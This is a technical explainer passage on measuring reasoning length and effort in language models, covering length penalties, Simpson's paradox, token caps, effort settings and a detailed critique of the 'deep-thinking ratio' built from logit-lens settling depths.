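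Their remedy applies only to questions where all 32 responses are correct, so it doesn't affect hard questions. It truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, provided this removes at least 32 tokens, and then checks the shortened response again. If truncation removed the answer, the reward falls to 0 and the response gets an advantage of about −5.6, while the other 31 get about +0.18 each. This large penalty helps explain how the method can work even though it truncates only around 0.5% of responses.

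After additional training at a strict setting, a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion weights went from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. Some of the gain probably came from the additional training, since another model trained further from the same starting point reached 40% with 9,430 tokens. With a 32-billion-weight model, the same strict setting cut the length by three quarters but lowered accuracy from 72% to 65%. A looser setting cut the length by 60% and kept accuracy at 73%. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, though some of it was useful.

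A rise in reasoning length between two versions of a model is therefore weak evidence of more work. Questions that both versions always answer correctly make a good baseline. If traces grow by half on those questions, growth of the same size on other questions needs no further explanation.

### Habits of style

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compares reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B. On an AIME problem about the apples on six trees, R1 wrote an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 268. GPT-OSS-120B used clipped phrases and little formatting, and it checked its result far less often. When asked which continent Brazil is on, GPT-OSS-120B restated the question and answered it. R1 double-checked the answer, then wrote about whether the user had a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere.

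The open models of mid-2025 generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as the closed ones. These ratios are rough, because the comparison used only five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles, and they vary by subject. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many tokens as the most efficient closed models on knowledge questions, but about three times as many on mathematics. No single conversion factor would make two models' token counts comparable, even if both models used the same compute per token.

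Some of the reported counts were wrong. For Claude models, the API sometimes counted only the tokens in a summary of the trace, and for some other models the reasoning count was larger than the count for the whole response. Nous Research detected hidden text by dividing the visible characters by the billed tokens. The ratio was 3 to 3.4 characters per token for open models, which is normal for English text, but about 0.3 for OpenAI's models because most of the trace was missing.

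Language and layout also change the token count, though perhaps less independently of accuracy than one might expect. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in bullet points, without spaces, in numbers only or in Chinese, among other styles. Most of the prompts fell on a single curve of accuracy against length, so styles with the same token count had about the same accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that tokens are mostly decoration. But the models' default reasoning was much longer than it needed to be for nearly the same accuracy. It therefore sits on a flat part of the curve, where style can change length with little effect on accuracy. These were conventional models. Reasoning models typically check their work repeatedly, which leaves more to cut.

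Researchers can remove the effect of a model's general wordiness by comparing the length of each trace with the lengths of the same model's other attempts at the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) subtracts the average length of the correct attempts from the trace's length, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the correct attempts' lengths. If a model used three times as many words for everything, the difference and the standard deviation would both triple, so the result would stay the same. This method can't remove the effect of an intermittent habit, such as a redundant check that appears in half of the attempts.

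### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Mixing questions of different difficulty can reverse the apparent relation between length and accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two lengths on an easy question and on a hard one:

| Question | Tokens | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 20 | 80 |
| Hard | 16,000 | 30 | 70 |

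Longer attempts are correct more often on both questions, by 5 percentage points on the easy one and 10 on the hard one. But if we pool all 400 attempts, the correct ones average about 3,900 tokens and the wrong ones about 10,800. The correlation between length and correctness is +0.09 within the easy question and +0.12 within the hard one, but −0.57 in the pool. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because nearly all the long attempts are at the hard question, so length mostly indicates which question the model was answering.

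Published comparisons often pool questions in this way. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on medical questions averaged 8,118 characters when its answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was correct. The paper suggests treating reasoning under about 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer can be trusted. That may work, because length can predict errors just by indicating which questions are hard. But that doesn't mean R1 would have made fewer mistakes on those questions if it had written less.

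The simplest remedy is to compare attempts only within each question and then average the differences. In the example, this gives a gain of 7.5 points for the longer attempts. Sorting questions by difficulty level is less exact but can still help. Feng and colleagues found no significant relation between length and accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond as a whole, but found one among the questions rated hard for graduates.

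In real data, unlike in the example, shorter attempts at the same question are usually more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many answers to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. Choosing the shortest raised average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, depending on the model, and choosing the longest lowered average accuracy across all the benchmarks by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Feng and colleagues' within-question results agree. Pooling questions therefore explains only part of the link between long traces and wrong answers.

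The link between length and accuracy is also stronger for some questions than for others. In *To Think or Not to Think*, length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and lower for shorter and longer attempts. A set of very easy and very hard questions could therefore show no relation between length and accuracy within each question, even if length matters a great deal for questions of intermediate difficulty.

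### Naturally long traces and lengthened ones

If the longer of two attempts at the same question is more often wrong, the extra reasoning may have caused the mistake, or the model may have made a mistake early and written more because it was stuck. Researchers have to change the length themselves to tell these apart.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied both natural and controlled variation in reasoning length. In the natural condition, they sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Since every question appears once at every rank, differences in question difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. In the controlled condition, they asked for more or less reasoning, using token budgets or effort settings.

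"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" describes several tasks designed to bring out harmful overthinking. In one, the prompt says that the user has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, both when it was asked to reason for longer and when it chose the length itself. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. The extra reasoning probably caused errors in Opus 4, while R1's long traces seem more likely to be a symptom of it already being distracted.

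In logic puzzles where a solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, accuracy again fell more consistently with length in the natural condition than in the controlled one. In the shortest traces, the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it tried every arrangement and questioned earlier deductions.

Extra reasoning can also do work that changes the answer but makes it worse. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, a larger reasoning budget led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this.

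These results don't show that long reasoning is harmful in general, since Gema and colleagues found no decline with length on standard arithmetic tests. Their controlled condition also changes the instructions as well as the length. The number of tokens used followed the requested budget only loosely, and for Claude the lowest setting turned reasoning off.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) ran a cleaner intervention in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They took traces in which Qwen3-14B had ended with a wrong answer and kept only the beginning. From the same partial trace, they either forced an immediate answer or let the model continue reasoning. Immediate answers were right in 20% to 30% of cases, depending on the test and where the trace was cut, while answers after further reasoning were right in 27% to 38%. Continuing raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points in each of the six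 comparisons. So more reasoning can help from a given point even if the longest complete traces tend to be the worst. The gain was limited, since 37% to 51% of the continued traces still ended in the original wrong answer.

Several studies describe a reasoning length at which accuracy is highest. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives this length from theory and credits Yuyang Wu and others with observing one in 2025. It also predicts that more capable models need less reasoning. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the optimal length for a Qwen2.5 model rose steadily from grade-school problems through five levels of competition mathematics, and more powerful models settled on shorter traces. *Critical Thinking* found a peak in accuracy for many models on a range of logic and tracking tasks.

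Much of the evidence would fit together if accuracy peaked at some optimal reasoning length. More reasoning would supply missing steps up to that length, but beyond it would give the model more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct answer. If most natural samples are already longer than the optimum, the shortest will tend to be the best. But natural samples can also show a peak when length itself has no effect, if the short failures come from careless attempts and the long ones from attempts that got stuck. The optimum also depends on the question and the model, so no single length is best for all cases. For the hardest AIME problems, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* found no clear optimum, only a decline at greater lengths.

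### Token caps and the traces that survive them

Most experiments limit how many tokens a model may write, and many count an unfinished trace as wrong. This can make longer attempts look less accurate, even when they are compared only with other attempts at the same question. In the example with two questions, a cap of 10,000 tokens would cut off the 100 longest attempts at the hard question, and they would all count as wrong. Accuracy on that question would then appear to fall from 20% to 0% as length increased, although the longer attempts would have been right 30% of the time if they had finished.

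Leaving out unfinished traces creates a different bias because it removes the attempts that needed the most tokens. *Don't Overthink it* left them out because they were often stuck in endless loops. This probably made its longest traces look better than they were, so it doesn't undermine the finding that shorter ones did better. In other experiments, many unfinished traces may have been on their way to a correct answer. The choice to leave them out matters most when many traces hit the limit, as in Oladri and colleagues' test on older AIME problems.

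A related mistake is to stop every trace at a certain length and look only at those still running. Easy questions finish early and drop out, so the survivors come more and more from hard questions. Carlon and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond, forcing an answer from every unfinished trace at several lengths:

| Tokens | Still reasoning | Accuracy of those still reasoning | Accuracy of all traces |
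| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 512 | 99.0% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| 2,048 | 76.8% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| 8,192 | 18.7% | 29.7% | 59.1% |
| 16,384 | 0% | – | 62.6% |

In the last column, a trace that has finished keeps its answer. Between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, accuracy among traces still running fell by 14 points, while overall accuracy rose by almost 6. The first figure is imprecise because only 37 traces were still running at 8,192 tokens, but a fall is understandable because the group changes as traces finish. Someone who saw only the third column might mistakenly conclude that reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens lowers accuracy.

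Carlon and colleagues also checked that accuracy rose because of the text of the partial traces, not just their length. They replaced each partial trace with one of equal length from another question. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 52% to 34%, lower than with random tokens (39%) or with the original tokens shuffled (43%).

### Effort settings compared at equal length

Plotting final accuracy against final length can show that low effort uses fewer tokens, but not whether its reasoning is better per token. To test that, Carlon and colleagues compared effort settings at equal length. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B three times at each setting on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. If a low-effort run finished after 400 tokens, they cut the high-effort run on the same question at 400 tokens and forced an answer from both. They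 did the same with medium effort. All forced answers used the medium setting, so the setting at answer time couldn't account for any difference.

| Model and test | Effort | Completed lower-effort run | High-effort run cut at the same length | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | Low | 55.9% | 41.4% | 14.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 64.9% | 47.5% | 17.4 |
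| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | Low | 64.2% | 43.3% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 72.4% | 54.4% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | Low | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 68.5% | 44.9% | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro | Low | 75.5% | 49.2% | 26.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 79.1% | 54.9% | 24.2 |

The lower setting scored higher every time, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. On open-ended mathematics problems, where the model can't guess from a list of options, the gaps were larger, at 33.5 to 42 points, though these figures come from single runs.

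The comparison favours the lower setting because the lower-effort run ended on its own. It had reached a conclusion and often stated it in the text, so a forced answer can copy it. The high-effort run was usually cut off partway through its reasoning.

To see how much finishing mattered, the researchers also compared all runs at 512 tokens. The lower settings were still ahead, by 2.8 to 19 points, mostly because of pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. For GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, these pairs accounted for 15.8 points of low effort's 19-point lead. When both runs were unfinished, the differences were small, inconsistent and not statistically clear. The unfinished pairs are also a selected group, since they exclude every question that low effort could finish within 512 tokens.

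The high-effort setting could still be more accurate when it ran to completion. The ranking of the settings therefore depends on the token limit, and a lower-effort setting's lead at 500 tokens doesn't show that the longer trace was wasted.

At that point, the completed lower-effort answers were right more often than the answers from interrupted high-effort runs, but when they were wrong, they had usually given the correct option almost no probability. Between 21% and 36% of all completed lower-effort answers gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the answers from interrupted high-effort runs.

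The effort setting affects how a reasoning trace begins as well as where it stops. A simple text classifier that saw only the first 64 tokens of a GPT-OSS trace was 70% accurate at identifying which of the three settings had produced it, compared with 33% for guessing. Low-effort traces from GPT-OSS-20B began with more digits and arithmetic signs and mentioned fewer alternative approaches. This counts against treating effort purely as a limit on length, as Hu and Wang do, since a limit wouldn't affect the first few lines.

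Carlon and colleagues also tested written instructions, using Qwen3-14B. Telling the model how many tokens it could use shortened its traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace had about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Fewer than 2% of the traces stayed within the 512-token limit. Accuracy at equal length rose or fell by at most 2 points. The instruction therefore shortened the traces with little sign of better or worse reasoning, as we would expect from a change of style.

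A plain request worked better: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." On MMLU-Pro, this instruction cut the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in pairs where neither run had finished, so the unfinished reasoning had improved too. By 2,048 tokens, the advantage had shrunk to an uncertain 1 point. In a less carefully controlled experiment with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the instruction lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

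### A design that controls these effects

An experiment testing whether length measures necessary work should use one version of one model, with a fixed prompt and language. It should also fix the effort setting or treat each setting as a separate experiment.

The problems should require different, known amounts of work but otherwise look alike. For example, each prompt could list 50 people and their managers, and the question could be who is 5, 10 or 20 levels above a given employee. The prompts would be equally long and familiar, but the number of lookups would vary. Researchers should run the model on each problem many times and compare attempts at the same problem before averaging across problems.

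Researchers could study how length affects accuracy by stopping each reasoning trace at several randomly chosen points and forcing an answer. Traces that finish before a stopping point would keep their original answers. Comparing the same trace at different lengths rules out differences in difficulty and style between traces. Replacing each partial trace with one of equal length from another problem would show how much of the accuracy depends on the content. The overall cap on length should be high enough that few traces reach it, and the researchers should report how many do.

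Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting four results separately:

- how often the model finishes with a correct answer before a deadline
- how often its answer is correct when someone stops it
- how two conditions compare when both are still unfinished
- how much probability the model gives to the correct answer

If traces were longer for 20 lookups than for 5, and forced answers became correct only after the model wrote the last lookup, the extra length would reflect work the model needed. If forced answers were already correct near the start of the longer traces, the extra length would be a response to the size of the number in the question.

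## How deep-thinking tokens are identified

A token count gives every token the same weight. The deep-thinking ratio instead depends on how late in the stack of layers the model's prediction of each token takes shape. Chen and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

1. For each token, turn the hidden state after every layer into a probability for every possible next token.
2. Measure how far each layer's prediction is from the final layer's prediction.
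3. Find the first layer whose prediction comes within a fixed distance of the final one. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Classify the token as a deep-thinking token if its settling depth is in roughly the last 15% of the layers.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens generated.

In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Chen and colleagues compare the model's layers to the floors of a building, where easy words settle on the ground floor and difficult ones settle only near the top. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how one reads the middle layers and what counts as settling.

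### Reading predictions from the middle layers

The first step uses the logit lens, which applies the output matrix W to the hidden state h after every layer l, not only the last:

pₗ = softmax(W·hₗ)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to a 48-layer GPT-2 model. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the eventual prediction was often among the leading candidates. After the words "model with 175", for example, the model's prediction was "million" before it changed to a comma. When the next word was "plasma", copied from earlier in the text, it became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

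The output matrix can usually turn a middle layer's hidden state into meaningful predictions, but this isn't guaranteed. If every layer rotated the hidden state before working on it, the model could produce the same final predictions while its middle layers decoded to gibberish. The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also discourages large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even so, according to the post, the lens reveals only some of the information in a hidden state.

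*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works badly on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read. The lens can also be biased, consistently giving some tokens more probability than the final layer does.

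Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

pₗ = logit lens(Aₗ·hₗ + bₗ)

The tuned lens uses a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ to translate each layer's hidden state into the form the final layer uses. Belrose and colleagues train them to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the final layer's, without changing the model. The tuned lens's predictions were less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the model's output.

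A token can appear to settle late because the model was still changing its prediction, or because earlier layers may have already held the prediction in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode. A tuned lens would probably make many tokens appear to settle earlier, which would lower the deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues use the logit lens, which needs no extra training.

Chen and colleagues' equation also omits normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers in a hidden state to a standard size before the model applies its output matrix. Belrose and colleagues include this step in the logit lens. Without it, doubling every number in a hidden state doubles every score, so softmax gives the top token a larger share of the probability even though the ranking stays the same. Anyone calculating the ratio should report whether they normalised the middle layers.

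### Measuring the distance between predictions

The second step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no". A prediction of 50% for each has an entropy of 1 bit. A prediction of 90% "yes" and 10% "no" has 0.47 bits, and a prediction of 100% for either word has 0 bits.

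The Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions p and q is

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½·H(p) − ½·H(q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average of the two predictions minus the average of their entropies. If the predictions are identical, their average is the same as each of them, so the divergence is 0. If they differ, the entropy of their average is higher than the average of their entropies, so the divergence is positive. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two predictions have no tokens in common, for example when one is certain of "yes" and the other of "no".

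If the final layer gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the divergences for different middle-layer predictions are:

| Middle layer's probability of "yes" | Divergence from the final layer |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

Chen and colleagues set the threshold, g, at 0.5, so a layer that gives "no" a probability of 80% counts as close to a final prediction that gives "yes" 90%.

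The threshold is similarly lenient with a full vocabulary. If the final layer gives one token a probability of 1, the divergence falls to 0.5 once a middle layer gives that token a probability of about 29%, regardless of how it distributes the rest. "Settled" therefore means that the middle layer gives the eventual prediction a substantial probability, though it may give another token a much higher one.

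The number of deep-thinking tokens also depends on the base of the logarithm used to calculate the divergence. With natural logarithms, the largest possible divergence is about 0.69, which *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives as log 2. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't specify a base, but they must have used base 2, because they also tested a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms, every token would have settled at the first layer under that threshold. Using natural logarithms with their default threshold of 0.5 would be equivalent to using a threshold of 0.72 bits. A probability of about 12% would then be enough for a token to settle, so fewer tokens would count as deep-thinking tokens.

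### Finding the settling depth

For each layer l, Chen and colleagues take the running minimum of the divergence, which is the smallest value at that layer or any earlier one. The settling depth c is the first layer at which the running minimum is no greater than g:

c = min{l : min(D₁, …, Dₗ) ≤ g}

Dₗ is the divergence between layer l and the final layer. It is always 0 at the final layer, so every token settles by that layer at the latest.

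Take two tokens in a model with ten layers, where layers 8 to 10 count as deep:

| Layer | Token A: divergence | Token B: divergence | Token B: running minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
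| 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A's divergence falls steadily, so its running minimum is the same as its divergence. It first drops below 0.5 at layer 8, which makes A a deep-thinking token. Token B's divergence drops below 0.5 at layer 3, so B counts as settled there, although its prediction moves away again and doesn't return until layer 9.

The running minimum has no effect on the settling depth, because it first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself. Chen and colleagues say that it enforces "a strict notion of settling", but the rule records when a prediction first comes close to the final one, even if it doesn't stay close. The rule therefore classifies B as an early-settling token, although B's prediction keeps changing in the deeper layers, which is what Chen and colleagues set out to detect.

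### Requiring lasting agreement

Under a stricter rule, the settling depth would be the first layer from which the divergence stays below the threshold through the final layer. Token A would still settle at layer 8, but token B would settle at layer 9 and become a deep-thinking token.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses this stricter rule, although it presents its measure as Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio. It keeps the threshold of 0.5 and the cut-off of 0.85, and normalises the hidden states. In three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 14 billion weights, 46% to 76% of the tokens counted as deep. Two GPT-OSS-120B responses that Chen and colleagues print as examples had ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%.

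The stricter rule can explain part of this gap. A token's settling depth is never earlier under this rule than under the original, so the ratio can only be higher or the same. But the two studies also used different models and problems, and possibly different normalisation, so the effect of the rule alone is unclear.

Older research requires lasting agreement across layers but considers only the most likely token. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier definition from Geva and colleagues, in which a saturation event is the point after which the top prediction stays the same in all remaining layers. The paper reports that in GPT-2 XL the top token tends to settle first, then the second most likely, then the third, so the rest of the prediction can keep changing after the top token has settled.

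Yuan-Chao Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applies the same rule to six open models. The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it compares | When a token settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First approach | All probabilities | The divergence first reaches 0.5 or less | Chen and colleagues |
| Lasting closeness | All probabilities | The divergence drops below 0.5 and stays there | Yauw and colleagues |
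| Lasting top token | Most likely token | The top token matches the final one and stays the same | Hu |

The top-token rule can give an earlier or later settling depth than divergence-based rules. Suppose a middle layer gives "no" a probability of 51% and "yes" 49%, and the final layer reverses those probabilities. The divergence is only about 0.0003, but the top token has changed. In another case, a middle layer might give the eventual token a probability of 10% and every other token less, while the final layer gives it 100%. The top token already matches at the middle layer, but the divergence is still 0.76.

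Hu counted the tokens whose top prediction settled in the last quarter of the layers. Their share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B, which was only pretrained, to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B, and was over half in five of the six models. Half of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens settled at least 87% of the way through the layers.

These shares are not deep-thinking ratios, because they use a different settling rule and cut-off. They also may not be typical of normal use, because Hu gave the models plain text without the usual chat format and always picked the most likely next token, which can produce endless repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama used only 45 different tokens.

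### Counting the deep-thinking tokens

For a model with L layers, the deep layers begin at layer ⌈ρ·L⌉, where ρ is the depth cut-off and the brackets mean rounding up. Chen and colleagues set ρ at 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, so layers 31 to 36 are deep. Because of the rounding, these make up nearly 17% of the layers rather than 15%.

For a response of T tokens, the deep-thinking ratio is then

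DTR = (number of tokens with c ≥ ⌈ρ·L⌉) / T

The ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens, so it can fall even as their number rises. Chen and colleagues give two attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at the same AIME 2025 geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710 deep-thinking tokens. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many despite the lower ratio.

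Adding tokens that settle early lowers the ratio. If a response has 30 deep-thinking tokens among 200, its ratio is 15%. Another 100 tokens of early-settling filler would lower it to 10%, even though the model would have done more work in total. The ratio is therefore still sensitive to style, even though it doesn't measure length directly.

Settling depth doesn't depend on which token the software picks, because it is measured by comparing the final layer's probabilities with those of earlier layers, all of which are computed before the token is picked. If the model gives "so" a probability of 70% and "but" 30%, the settling depth is the same whichever word is picked.

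Chen and colleagues plot a response to a GPQA science question layer by layer. The word "and", the "boxed" command that formats the answer, and the marker that ends the response settled early. The numbers after plus and equals signs settled late, as did the answer choice, "(D)". This fits the idea that routine text settles earlier than results.

Yauw and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their three models, the most common deep tokens were mainly spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". This may be partly because these tokens are common everywhere, so they could top the list even if each one were less likely than a number to settle late. To test this, researchers would need the share of each kind of token that settles late. The different settling rule could also matter, since it makes far more tokens count as deep. It will remain unclear whether deep-thinking tokens are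 mostly the important ones until someone compares the rules on the same text.

### The effect of the two settings

Raising the threshold g makes it easier to settle early, so fewer tokens count as deep. When the final layer is certain of one token, the thresholds that Chen and colleagues tested correspond to these probabilities in a middle layer:

| Threshold g | Probability at which the token settles |
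| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10% |

Chen and colleagues tested three thresholds on GPQA Diamond with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.012 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.962 at 0.5 and 0.820 at 0.75. They suggest that the lowest threshold counts too many tokens that took little effort. But a threshold of 0.25 is arguably closer to the everyday meaning of "settled", because it requires the eventual token to be clearly more probable than the alternatives. The measure seems to depend much more on when the token becomes a plausible candidate than on when it becomes the most probable one.

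The depth cut-off, ρ, made less difference. The correlation stayed between 0.916 and 0.979 for values of ρ from 0.8 to 0.95. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so these values start the deep region at layers 20, 21, 22 and 23.

Under the paper's definition, lowering ρ can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged, because every token that settles at layer 23 or later also settles at layer 20 or later. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that a lower ρ narrows the deep region and reduces the ratio, but later in the same discussion they describe 0.9 and 0.95 as the restrictive values.

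The mistake may come from the algorithm listing in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, which starts the deep region at ⌈(1 − ρ)·L⌉. With that formula, a lower ρ would reduce the ratio. But at the default ρ of 0.85, every token in GPT-OSS-20B that settles at layer 4 or later would count as a deep-thinking token. Since the predictions of early layers rarely resemble the final one, the ratio would be close to 1. The ratios in the paper's plot lie roughly between 0 and 0.4, so the experiments almost certainly used ⌈ρ·L⌉, and reimplementations should too.

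### Other ways to measure distance

Chen and colleagues also tried two other distances, using GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the final prediction p with a middle layer's prediction q:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes if p and q swap places, and it has no upper limit. The other alternative measure was cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. It doesn't use the output matrix, so it also registers changes in the hidden state that don't affect the prediction.

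The correlations between the resulting ratios and accuracy on two mathematics competitions were:

| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Chen and colleagues take this as support for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They suggest that KL divergence can be artificially small in early layers, where predictions are spread over many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives a very large KL divergence, about 17.6 bits, if the final layer is certain of one token and an early layer spreads its probability evenly over GPT-OSS's 201,088 tokens.

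The threshold is another possible explanation. The paper appears to use 0.5 for all three distances, even though they are on different scales. When the final layer is certain of a token, a middle layer must give that token a probability of at least 71% to meet a KL divergence threshold of 0.5 bits, compared with 29% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The KL requirement is even stricter than a Jensen–Shannon threshold of 0.25, at which the correlation also disappeared, though with a different model and test. A fair comparison would choose a suitable threshold for each distance before testing it, ideally using separate data.

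### What the calculation requires

Calculating the ratio requires the hidden state after every layer and the model's output matrix. Users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's products don't get these internal values. The companies could calculate the ratio for their own closed models, but outsiders can't check it unless the companies give them access. Chen and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families.

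Identifying deep-thinking tokens also takes a lot of computation. If the earlier example model, with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, has Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, applying the output matrix once takes about 1.05 billion operations. The deep region starts at layer 28, so confirming that a token is deep requires applying the matrix at all 27 earlier layers. This takes about 28 billion operations, compared with about 16 billion to generate the token in a short text.

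Requiring the divergence to stay within the threshold once it gets there would take less computation. Under that rule, a token is deep if its divergence is above the threshold at layer 27 or any later layer, so it is enough to check layers 27 to 31, which takes about 5 billion operations per token.

Researchers can identify deep-thinking tokens after the model has finished writing if they have its weights and the complete text, including the prompt. They run the text through the model and process the tokens in parallel. Running a closed model's text through an open model wouldn't work as a substitute, because the settling depths would describe the open model's predictions.

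## How well the deep-thinking ratio predicts correct answers

If late-settling tokens reflect useful work, responses with a larger share of them should be correct more often. Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.687 between this share, the deep-thinking ratio (DTR), and accuracy. The average correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be correct less often. They call the link with DTR robust, but each correlation behind the average rests on only five points, and none of their analyses controls for response length.

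### The main experiment

The study tested eight variants of four models. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each ran at low, medium and high effort. The other two variants were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's responses. Each variant answered questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond, giving 32 combinations of variant and benchmark.

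In each of these settings, the model answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the responses by DTR, divided them into five equal bins and calculated the accuracy in each bin. They then computed the Pearson correlation between DTR and accuracy across the five bins. They did the same for token count and for four measures of the model's confidence:

- Log probability is the average of log pₜ(yₜ) over the response, where pₜ(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t.
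- Negative perplexity is −exp(−x), where x is the log probability just defined.
- Negative entropy is the average of −H(pₜ), where H is the entropy.
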